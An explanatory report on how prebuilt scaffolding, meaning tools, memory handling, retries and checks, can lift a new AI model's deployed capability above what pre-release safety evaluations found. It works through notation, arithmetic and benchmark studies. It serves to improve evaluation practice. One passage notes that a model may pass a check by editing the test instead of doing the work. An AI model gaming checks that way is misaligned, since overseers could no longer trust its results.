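# Prebuilt scaffolding and hidden capability at the release of AI models

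## What scaffolds are and what the claim about release day says

A scaffold is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, prompts, memory, retries and checks. It lets the model work through a task in many steps instead of answering a single question. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are commercial scaffolds for writing software, and open-source communities publish many others. Engineers can often reuse a scaffold with new models, so when a new model is released, scaffolds for it already exist.

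A developer tests its model for safety before release, in whatever scaffold the testers have. Customers then put the model into the best scaffold they have, and within hours or days they may be running a system that no tester examined. The claim is that deployed capability can therefore jump at release beyond what the tests found. Commentators disputed in 2025 whether this gap exists, and the answer depends on several facts about scaffolds, models and tests.

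### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and no loop, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program.

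That other software is the scaffold, and an agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it take actions in sequence. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as one model paired with one "harness", the other common word for a scaffold. There, the model supplies language understanding, reasoning, plans and proposed actions. The harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions it may take, where earlier results are stored and how errors are detected. Usage varies. The Hugging Face glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but it also records a broader use in which "harness" means everything except the model.

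Scaffolds vary a lot in what they contain. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied how scaffolds affect test results, list command-line access, file editors and search tools; rules about what to keep in the model's limited working text; planning prompts; pre-written guidance on particular kinds of task; calls to other models; procedures for choosing among several attempts; and steps in which the model criticises its own work.

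### One coding task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent. An invented example shows how it runs. An online shop charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes, so one of its automatic tests fails. A programmer types a request to fix the error.

The scaffold assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of which folders it may change, the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which outputs either a final message or a tool call, in this case a call to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, appends the error message to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then calls for the file with the discount code to be opened, and the scaffold appends the file.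 Next, the model calls for an edit and another test run. This time a different test fails, because the edit rounds the price too early, and the scaffold appends that failure too. After a second edit the tests pass, and the model outputs a message saying that the total is now correct. Because this message contains no tool call, the loop ends and the programmer has control again.

During the repair, the model had access to earlier steps only because the scaffold sent their text again. That text keeps growing, and a long repair can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (pieces of words) it can handle in one call. Codex deals with this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. A cruder scaffold might just cut off the oldest part, which could include the error message that explained the problem.

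A simple loop like this, in which the agent acts, sees the result and repeats, is called ReAct. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, uses both ReAct and a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each command in the same repair, Triframe would have one copy of the model advise on strategy, several copies propose actions in parallel, and further copies rate the proposals. It would then execute only the highest-rated proposal. Both scaffolds would use the same model, but the resulting agents are different and may well differ in how often they finish the repair.

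### Testing before release

A pre-release evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside group with early access, runs on a model before customers get it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the usual vocabulary. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success, each attempt at it is a trial, and a grader scores the result. Testers run several trials per task because a model's output varies between runs. A test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic points out, so there is no score for the model alone on a task that requires acting.

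A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't find the set-up in which it can. Elicitation is the attempt to rule out the second explanation by using better prompts, better scaffolds, further training on similar tasks (fine-tuning) or more computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do when better elicited. In an early attempt to study this gap, METR (2024) combined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with scaffolds to make a series of increasingly strong agents, starting from the raw model before any finishing work. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably used a different base model, so a better score could have come from that base model rather than from the work done on top of it.

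Developers use these scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, for instance in breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, at which their safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards. If the measured ability is below the threshold, the developer may release the model with ordinary protections. An elicitation gap can therefore lead a developer to release a model without the stronger safeguards its actual abilities call for.

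Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the scaffold that customers will actually use when the purpose is to predict typical performance, and running several scaffolds and taking the best result when the purpose is to find a system's maximum. Many public rankings instead aim to compare models fairly. SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real software repairs, does this by running every model in the same minimal ReAct loop, and it keeps a separate leaderboard for scaffolds of all kinds. A score from the minimal loop is useful for ranking two models, but it is a poor estimate of the highest score either could reach, which people need to make decisions about dangerous abilities.

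### Four conditions

For scaffolds to cause a jump in capability that pre-release tests missed, and for the jump to matter, four things must all be true:

1. Scaffolds add capability, so that the same model does more in a good one than in a plain one.
2. Scaffolds that already exist work on a new model at once.
3. The people who tested the model before release did not use equally good scaffolds.
4. The difference is large enough to change a safety decision.

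A scaffold can greatly improve a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, using a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9%, and cost less to run, in a scaffold that preserves its private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

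Those are puzzle games, though, and ARC Prize keeps its standard scaffold plain so that it can compare developers on equal terms. The figures show that the effect can be large, but they are no evidence that safety testers use scaffolds that plain.

Whether an existing scaffold works immediately with a new model depends partly on how it connects to the model. Mini-SWE-agent, a coding scaffold whose main class has fewer than 100 lines of code, is easy to connect. Its only tool is the command line, and it doesn't use the models' own interface for tool calls, so it runs with any model. SWE-bench (2025) showed how easily models can be swapped in this scaffold by changing one line of code so that it picked at random between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 at every step. The agent kept working with the same prompts. A version that alternated between the two models solved 333 of 500 tasks,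 more than either model solved alone.

Commercial products can also adopt a new model quickly. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a customer that was putting the model into the existing scaffold of Devin, a coding agent, "on launch day". The quotation comes from the seller's announcement, and it cites results on the customer's internal benchmark, so the customer had presumably tried the model beforehand. Anthropic describes a somewhat slower pace, in which teams with their own tests can work out a new model's strengths, tune their prompts and upgrade in days, while teams without such tests take weeks. A scaffold that runs with a new model may still not improve its results. On GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, Gundlach and colleagues found that moving from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one improved some models' results and worsened others'.

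The condition about testers is the one that can most obviously fail. But METR found no statistically significant difference between two commercial coding scaffolds and the kind an evaluator puts together, although many people assume that so much investment must make the commercial ones better. It compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. The comparison used METR's "time horizon" measure, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

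METR's comparison is limited because it covers just two models and used rough adaptations of the two products. Its tasks also run without a human checking in, while people mostly use the products interactively. Still, where an evaluator's scaffold is as good as the public ones, pre-release tests don't miss capability because of scaffolding, however much scaffolds add in general.

The size of the gain from a scaffold matters only relative to the threshold at which a developer treats a model as dangerous. If a model is just below that threshold, two extra points can be enough to cross it. Even a thirty-point gain can be irrelevant when the model is far below the threshold or the developer already treats it as dangerous.

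### A notation and a worked example

Let S(m,h) be the score of model m in scaffold h. When comparing scaffolds, everything else has to stay fixed: the tasks, the token budget (the limit on how much text the model may read and write during one task) and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. In the ARC Prize figures, GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two scaffolds were 35.9 points apart at its maximum reasoning setting. At the low setting they were 80.5 points apart, because the score in the standard scaffold fell to 17.5% while the other hardly changed. A comparison that changes both the scaffold and the reasoning setting can't separate their effects.

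Three quantities follow from the notation. The scaffolding overhang at release is the score in the best scaffold that exists on release day minus the score in the best scaffold that testers used before release, for the same model and the same tasks:

overhang(m) = S(m, best existing) − S(m, best used in tests)

Apart from measurement noise, the overhang can't be negative, because the testers' own scaffolds are among those that exist. It is zero when the testers already had the best scaffold.

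The release jump is the change in score when a new model replaces an old one inside an unchanged scaffold:

jump(h) = S(new, h) − S(old, h)

The scaffold–model interaction is the extent to which a scaffold helps one model more than another. For a public scaffold p and an evaluator's scaffold e, it is

interaction = [S(new, p) − S(new, e)] − [S(old, p) − S(old, e)]

Here is an invented case, with scores in per cent.

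| | Evaluator's scaffold | Best public scaffold | Overhang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| New model | 50 | 68 | 18 |
| Release jump | 10 | 23 | |

The evaluator sees a 10-point improvement from one model to the next, while a customer who swaps the new model into the public scaffold sees 23 points. The overhang grows from 5 to 18 points, so the interaction is 18 − 5 = 13 points, which is also 23 − 10.

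Suppose a safety framework sets its threshold at 60, and an evaluator testing a new model without the public scaffold measures 50. The evaluator knows that the public scaffold added 5 points to the old model's score, so they adjust the new score to 55 and conclude that the model is below the threshold. But in the public scaffold, the new model scores 68. Testers could measure the gain once and correct for it if it were the same for every model, but scaffolds and models interact, so the gain differs between models. The only sure way to find the gain for a new model is to run it in the public scaffold, which a tester with early access could in principle do.

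A large release jump does not by itself show an overhang. If the new model in the table scored 63 in the evaluator's scaffold instead of 50, the customer and the evaluator would both see a jump of 23 points. The overhang would stay at 5, the interaction would be zero, and the tests would have caught the model crossing the threshold. Excited customers who report on release day are mostly comparing S(new, p) with S(old, p), and they leave out the scores in the evaluator's scaffold.

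Interaction can also be negative. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold and 100% in the one that keeps its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so the gap between scaffolds shrank from 37.2 points to 29.7, an interaction of −7.5. But scores in the better scaffold had almost no room to rise, so the shrinkage reflects the 100% ceiling more than any difference between the models. Gundlach and colleagues convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, partly because a point gained near 100% often represents more ability than a point gained in the middle of the scale. The interaction in the invented example is still positive after this conversion, with the public scaffold adding about 0.20 to the old model's log-odds and 0.75 to the new one's.

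### Two other gaps

Some techniques discovered long after a model's release can improve its performance without expensive retraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* calls them post-training enhancements. They include scaffolding, better prompts, tool use, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. The study measures their value as the increase in training computation that would bring the same improvement, often a factor of five or more. If somebody invents a scaffold four months after release and the new model in the table goes from 68 to 75, the full elicitation gap becomes 25 points. The overhang at release is still 18, because it counts only the points testers could have found with software that existed then. To allow for later improvements, Epoch AI recommends a "safety buffer" in developers' policies,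 so that restrictions apply before a model's measured ability becomes dangerous.

The phrase "capability overhang" also has a different meaning in business and economic writing. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary customers use them. Its main evidence is that a heavy ChatGPT user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user with the same subscription. Mollick's *The Overhang* (2026) uses the phrase the same way. This gap reflects the slow spread of skills and habits among customers, and it can be very large even when the scaffolding overhang is zero. It also matters less for a safety threshold, because a dangerous ability can do harm without being in common use, and one capable user with the public scaffold is enough to reach 68.

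## How the parts of a scaffold raise a model's performance

In the invented example above, the new model's score rose from 50 to 68 when it was moved from the evaluator's scaffold to the public one. Real gains of this kind come from tools, written guidance, control over what the model remembers, repeated attempts, division of the work among agents, and checks. These techniques differ a lot in how much they add and how they fail, and some add much more to a strong model than to a weak one.

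### Tools and their interfaces

A tool takes a request the model wrote in a fixed format, runs ordinary software and returns the result as text. If the model sends 4,817 × 362 to a calculator, it gets back 1,743,754 and doesn't have to predict the digits. A search engine returns facts that weren't in the training data. A command line lets the model change files and run programs.

A scaffold's interface affects performance, as does the software behind it. Suppose a model requests a 5,000-line file. One scaffold might print the whole file, while another prints only the 100 lines around the function named in the request, with line numbers. Both give access to the same file, but the second printout leaves the model less to read and makes it easier to specify an edit. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, an early coding agent, with first showing experimentally that redesigning this interface can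 substantially improve the same model's results on SWE-bench.

Tools that run code are especially useful, because the model can build further tools with them. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which gave the model a sandbox for its own programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program for navigation, then one for the combat rules, one for the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Small models can also play by writing code. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first 2026 milestone award for the same games with a small open model that writes and runs Python, in a scaffold that converts the state of the game into Python variables.

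Tools fail when the model picks the wrong one, gets the format wrong or misreads the result. The model also has to work out what to compute. A route-finding program is useless until the model has identified which squares are walls, so a tool that doesn't help one model can help its successor a lot. Epoch AI notes that enhancements often work only when models are large enough. One of its examples is Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools.

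### Written guidance

Guidance goes into the prompt before the model starts work. It may be a standing rule, a solved example or a procedure, such as the order in which a company's engineers check a failing database. An expert has to write the procedure only once, and it then helps any later model that can follow it, starting on the day that model is released.

Guo and colleagues argue that prompting mainly helps make clear what the user wants. On its own, it can't supply missing knowledge or track a situation that changes during the work. Many scaffolds therefore hold a library of guides and load one only when a task needs it.

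Guidance hurts performance when it is wrong for the particular case. A long guide takes up context that the model may need for the task. Guidance can also become outdated. An instruction to re-read every file before editing it might have helped an older model that lost track of file contents, but might only waste tokens with a newer one.

### Context and memory

A model's output in each call depends on the text it receives in that call, which the scaffold selects. The scaffold can cut or compact a long history, let the model keep notes, or preserve the model's private reasoning, which is the text the model writes for itself before it answers or calls a tool.

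In OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, the model thought for less time before each move and played more coherently. With compaction added, it wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

Compaction fails when the summary leaves out a detail the model later needs. The summary can also introduce a mistake, which the model may treat as fact because it no longer has the original. A scaffold can instead keep everything. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the ARC Prize 2026 paper track by giving a model the complete history of what it saw and did and letting it search that record with code. The model can still miss a detail by not searching for it.

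### Repeated sampling with selection

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A scaffold can take advantage of this by running the model several times on the same task and submitting one of the results. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance of success in k attempts is then

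1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts (p = 0.2) and the scaffold allows eight attempts (k = 8), the system's success rate is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%.

Some tasks do have checkers this good. A program that is supposed to break into a test server either gets in or doesn't. For a research plan nothing comparable exists, and the scaffold may have to use another call to a model as the checker. Suppose this checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the scaffold submits the first answer that the checker accepts. The checker accepts any given attempt with probability A = p + (1 − p)f, and a share p/A of the accepted answers is correct. The chance of success becomes

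(p/A) × [1 − (1 − A)^k]

For p = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Success with 8 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 71% |
| 25% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

When each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten caps the system's success rate at 71%, because a wrong answer is often the first to pass. On harder tasks, where the chance is 2%, wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1 and the cap falls to 17%. With a perfect checker, a system allowed 100 attempts would solve these harder tasks 87% of the time.

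Independence between attempts is a strong assumption too. A success rate of 20% could mean that the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, eight attempts are no better than one. Most real sets of tasks are presumably somewhere in between.

A scaffold without a checker can submit the model's most common answer. This works if the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, so it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake.

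The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a test of an early OpenAI reasoning model, a run with 6 samples per task cost $2,680 for 100 tasks, and a run with 1,024 samples per task used 172 times as much computation. A customer who pays for eight attempts therefore has a larger token budget than a tester who allows one, as well as a different scaffold. Part of the gap between 20% and 83% might close if the tester let the single attempt run longer.

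### Splitting work among agents

A scaffold can also divide a task, give each part to a separate agent and have one agent assemble the results. Each agent then needs only the text relevant to its part, and several can work at once. The agents may be copies of one model, but Guo and colleagues describe some recent systems that use different models for planning, coding and verification.

Splitting a task into parts works very well with repeated sampling. If a program consists of five functions and the model writes each one correctly half the time, all five are right in one attempt out of 32, or about 3%. With eight attempts at the whole program and a perfect test of the finished product, the chance of success is 22%. But if the scaffold can test each function separately and allows eight attempts at each, the chance of getting all five right is (1 − 0.5^8)^5, or 98%. The model writes at most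 40 functions in both cases. Separate testing does better because the scaffold can keep a correct function even when the ones written alongside it are wrong.

A system called Parsel does something similar when no tests exist for the separate parts of a program. According to Epoch AI, it has a model break a programming task into descriptions of functions, generates several versions of each function, and searches for a combination that passes the tests for the whole program. Its pass rate was 75% higher than when complete programs were sampled directly from the coding models of the time.

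Dividing the task is the weak point, because five functions can each pass their own tests and still not fit together. For instance, one might return a price in cents while another expects dollars. If each of the five has a 95% chance of fitting, the 98% falls to about 76%. Some tasks can hardly be divided at all, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Checking and retrying

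Unlike repeated sampling, which starts afresh each time, a retry continues from a failure and gives the model evidence of what went wrong. In the discount-code repair described earlier, the second edit worked because the scaffold had appended the message from the failed test. The check examines the result of a step and either lets the work continue or describes the fault. According to Guo and colleagues, good prompts and good context lack this feedback, because they improve what goes into a step but can't detect that the step has failed.

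A check can miss an error or raise a false alarm. The model may also pass the check without doing the work, for example by editing the test so that it passes. But even an imperfect check has a very large effect on a long task, because small errors accumulate if they aren't caught.

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each step right with probability r. It finishes with probability r^n. Now add a scaffold that catches 80% of failed steps and retries each of them once, with the same chance of success as before. The reliability of a step becomes

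r + (1 − r) × 0.8 × r

This is 0.972 for r = 0.90 and 0.988 for r = 0.95. The table shows the effect of a new model that raises r from 0.90 to 0.95.

| Steps in the task | Without checks: old → new | Gain | With checks: old → new | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% → 95% | 5 points | 97.2% → 98.8% | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 12.2% → 35.8% | 23.7 points | 56.7% → 78.5% | 21.9 points |
| 50 | 0.5% → 7.7% | 7.2 points | 24.2% → 54.7% | 30.5 points |

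A short test can almost completely hide a jump in performance. In the good scaffold, success on single steps rises by only 1.6 points, so close to the maximum score that an evaluator could mistake the gain for noise. For a customer who gives the same system a 50-step task, the success rate rises from about one in four to more than one in two.

An evaluator who uses the long task but leaves out the checks can also miss the jump. Without checks, the new model finishes 7.7% of the time, so there is a 45% chance that it never finishes in ten trials. The evaluator might then conclude that the task is beyond both models.

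The scaffold doesn't always enlarge the gain, however. On the 20-step task, the new model improves on the old one by 23.7 points without checks and 21.9 with them. The scaffold–model interaction is about +23 points at 50 steps and −2 points at 20, and it changes sign between 21 and 22 steps. Because success can't go below zero or above 100%, a change in r affects success most when success is in the middle of that range. The scaffold moves the models from the bottom of the range into the middle on the 50-step task, but on the 20-step task they are already well above the bottom without it.

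The scaffold's effect on the new model's improvement also depends on the choice of scale. In log-odds, the improvement on the 50-step task is about 2.8 without checks and 1.3 with them, so the scaffold makes it smaller. Percentage points are still the better unit for someone who wants to know how often a model will succeed at a dangerous task.

The assumption about retries is generous, because a model that fails a step may well fail it again for the same reason. If a retry is only half as likely to succeed as a first attempt, the 50-step figures with checks fall to 3.7% for the old model and 20.7% for the new one. The gain is still 17 points, more than twice the gain without checks. Real tasks also have steps of unequal difficulty, and some errors do no harm. The arithmetic therefore shows how a jump could stay hidden, but not how large it would be for any actual model.

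### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the handling of context accounted for most of the scaffold's measured effect on performance. An agent has to infer the goal of each game by exploring, as *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) explains. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with human players, so a model that solves a game inefficiently loses points.

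ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, both in its standard scaffold and in the "Provider Adapter" scaffold, which retains reasoning and compacts long histories. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
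| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference to the score in the standard scaffold but hardly any in the adapter, where the small differences may well be due to chance. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where the model with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats the same model at maximum effort in the standard scaffold by 34 points.

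If the model produces no private reasoning at the setting in that row, the adapter has none to preserve, and the 61.5-point difference must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. The table doesn't show how much each of the two features contributes, or why the standard scaffold did worse with low effort than with none.

The better scaffold also cost less at every effort level. In the 167 cases where both scaffolds solved the same public or semi-private game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. So, unlike with repeated sampling, extra computation can't explain this gain. With the adapter at maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of game levels.

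The adapter relies on context handling that OpenAI designed for its own models, whereas the startup Poetiq built its software around other companies' models. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex. A developer that tests its own model has these settings from the start, so the result is good evidence that an outside evaluator with a neutral scaffold can badly underestimate a model, but weak evidence that the developer would.

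When OpenAI published its higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, ARC Prize defended its neutral scaffold as the fair basis for comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. From September, ARC Prize reported both kinds of score because it thought they measured different things.

Later models show the same pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% in the adapter in November, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list with one score per release, has Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list omits the scaffold, but its figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their adapter scores. If Fable's 97.72% also came from an adapter, whether it ranks above GPT-6.2 depends on the scaffold.

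Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. Many news reports set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage did so without a caveat. The 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The gain between models was therefore about 55 points with the scaffold unchanged, and the other 37 points came from changing the scaffold.

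OpenAI's context handling added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for Sol comes from the public games and the other two from ARC Prize's own tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, the figures fit the arithmetic of long tasks, by which the gain should first grow and then shrink as models improve.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on a puzzle benchmark and points on a coding benchmark don't measure the same thing, so it is hard to say which part of a scaffold adds most. The Epoch AI study of post-training enhancements, which Tom Davidson and three co-authors wrote in 2023, uses the equivalent increase in training computation as a common unit and calls it the compute-equivalent gain. In principle, finding it takes four steps:

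1. Measure the performance of a model trained efficiently with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that an efficiently trained model would need to match the improved result without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. Such cases give a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. For example, Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train, and with its tools it outperformed GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training computation, so they put the gain above 20. However, GPT-3 was not efficiently trained by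 later standards, and a better-trained model could have matched it with less computation, so the true gain may be lower.

These are the study's estimates for some techniques that are close to the parts of a scaffold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training | Running cost, as multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
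| Prompting to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, a model with a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent that splits tasks and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on one coding benchmark | 0 | About 80 |

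The study uses "scaffolding" in a narrower sense and lists three techniques: LATS-style agents, Parsel and a method of searching through possible lines of thought. The authors could calculate a gain only for the agents, and that gain is relative to basic prompting with about one-eightieth of the running cost. They don't have high confidence in any individual estimate, though they think the estimates together are informative about the typical benefit. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is less useful overall than five times the training, because more training tends to help with everything, whereas a calculator, for example, helps only with sums.

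The need for one-time training affects which scaffolds can be used on the day a model is released. Toolformer, WebGPT and the trained checker all needed fine-tuning, and for Toolformer and WebGPT somebody would have to repeat it on each new model. Solved examples, step-by-step prompts and agents like LATS needed no fine-tuning, so a customer could use them with a new model at once.

These figures are dated because, since 2023, developers have increasingly trained planning, tool use, verification and error recovery into the models, a trend that Guo and colleagues call internalization. A current model that already reasons before it answers presumably gains much less from a prompt to think step by step, and one trained to call tools doesn't need Toolformer's extra training. However, the Epoch AI study observed that step-by-step prompting typically helped bigger models more, and it did not establish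 how the gains from enhancements change as training grows.

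## How much results change when only the scaffold changes

Customers normally choose a whole scaffold for a new model rather than individual parts. In 2026, several research groups measured the combined effect of the parts by running the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Some found differences of less than one percentage point and others found more than 40, mostly because they compared different scaffolds and models. A large difference matters for release day only if testers would have used the worse scaffold.

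### Large differences

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, after registering the hypotheses and design before collecting any data. The models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (weakest to strongest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In every scaffold, each model attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each, 53 from the test's easiest level and 86 from the next. The first scaffold was the ReAct loop that comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the same model filled all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

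At the harder level, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. These figures exclude attempts that hit a connection fault with Anthropic's web tool, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the difference falls to 14 points. Counted that way, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini, 10 for Sonnet and 6 for GPT-5.5.

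ReAct also had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so part of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than the division of work. This hardly matters to a customer, because the tools come with the scaffold. The two elaborate scaffolds had identical tools, and Gemini still scored 86.0% in one and 75.2% in the other.

The gap was larger still on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to get a scientific paper's published code to run and report a result from it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran GPT-5.4 on a corrected version with 39 tasks. It solved 94.9% of them in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for this benchmark. Yet CORE-Agent was the best of three scaffolds for Opus 4.6, which solved every task in it, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code and 82.1% in OpenCode, an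 open-source coding scaffold.

Two differences in the logs may explain the gap between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. This worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Across all models, agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program from scratch. Agents chose the direct fix in 82% of cases in Codex but only 49% in CORE-Agent.

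Public leaderboards contain many more pairings of models and scaffolds, although each submitting team chose its own settings. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench, by model and scaffold. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and had a gap of 29.8 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points among 20 models with at least three scaffolds each.

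Scaffolds differ even more in cost. Gundlach and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks. In some cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls roughly tenfold a year, so they equate the best switches with two years of progress. A cost difference can become a capability difference, because the budget for one attempt in the expensive scaffold would cover a hundred in the cheap one. The extra attempts are very valuable on tasks with a reliable checker.

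### Small differences

Most of these comparisons didn't establish how much scores vary when the same setup is rerun. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and two benchmarks of other kinds, then repeated the same combinations. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome on about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. Where they had enough data to limit the possible difference between two scaffolds, it was at most 2 to 5 points, and no scaffold was consistently best. There were exceptions for particular models, as OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one and 14 points ahead with another.

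Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench results that include a similar case. Opus 4.5 solved 384 of the 500 tasks (76.8%) in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 388 (77.6%) in OpenHands, a much richer scaffold with file editing, web browsing and interactive Python. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the mini-SWE-agent run used extended reasoning and the settings in such public results don't always match. With medium reasoning, the same model scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent. That is 2.4 points lower than with extended reasoning, three times the gap between the scaffolds.

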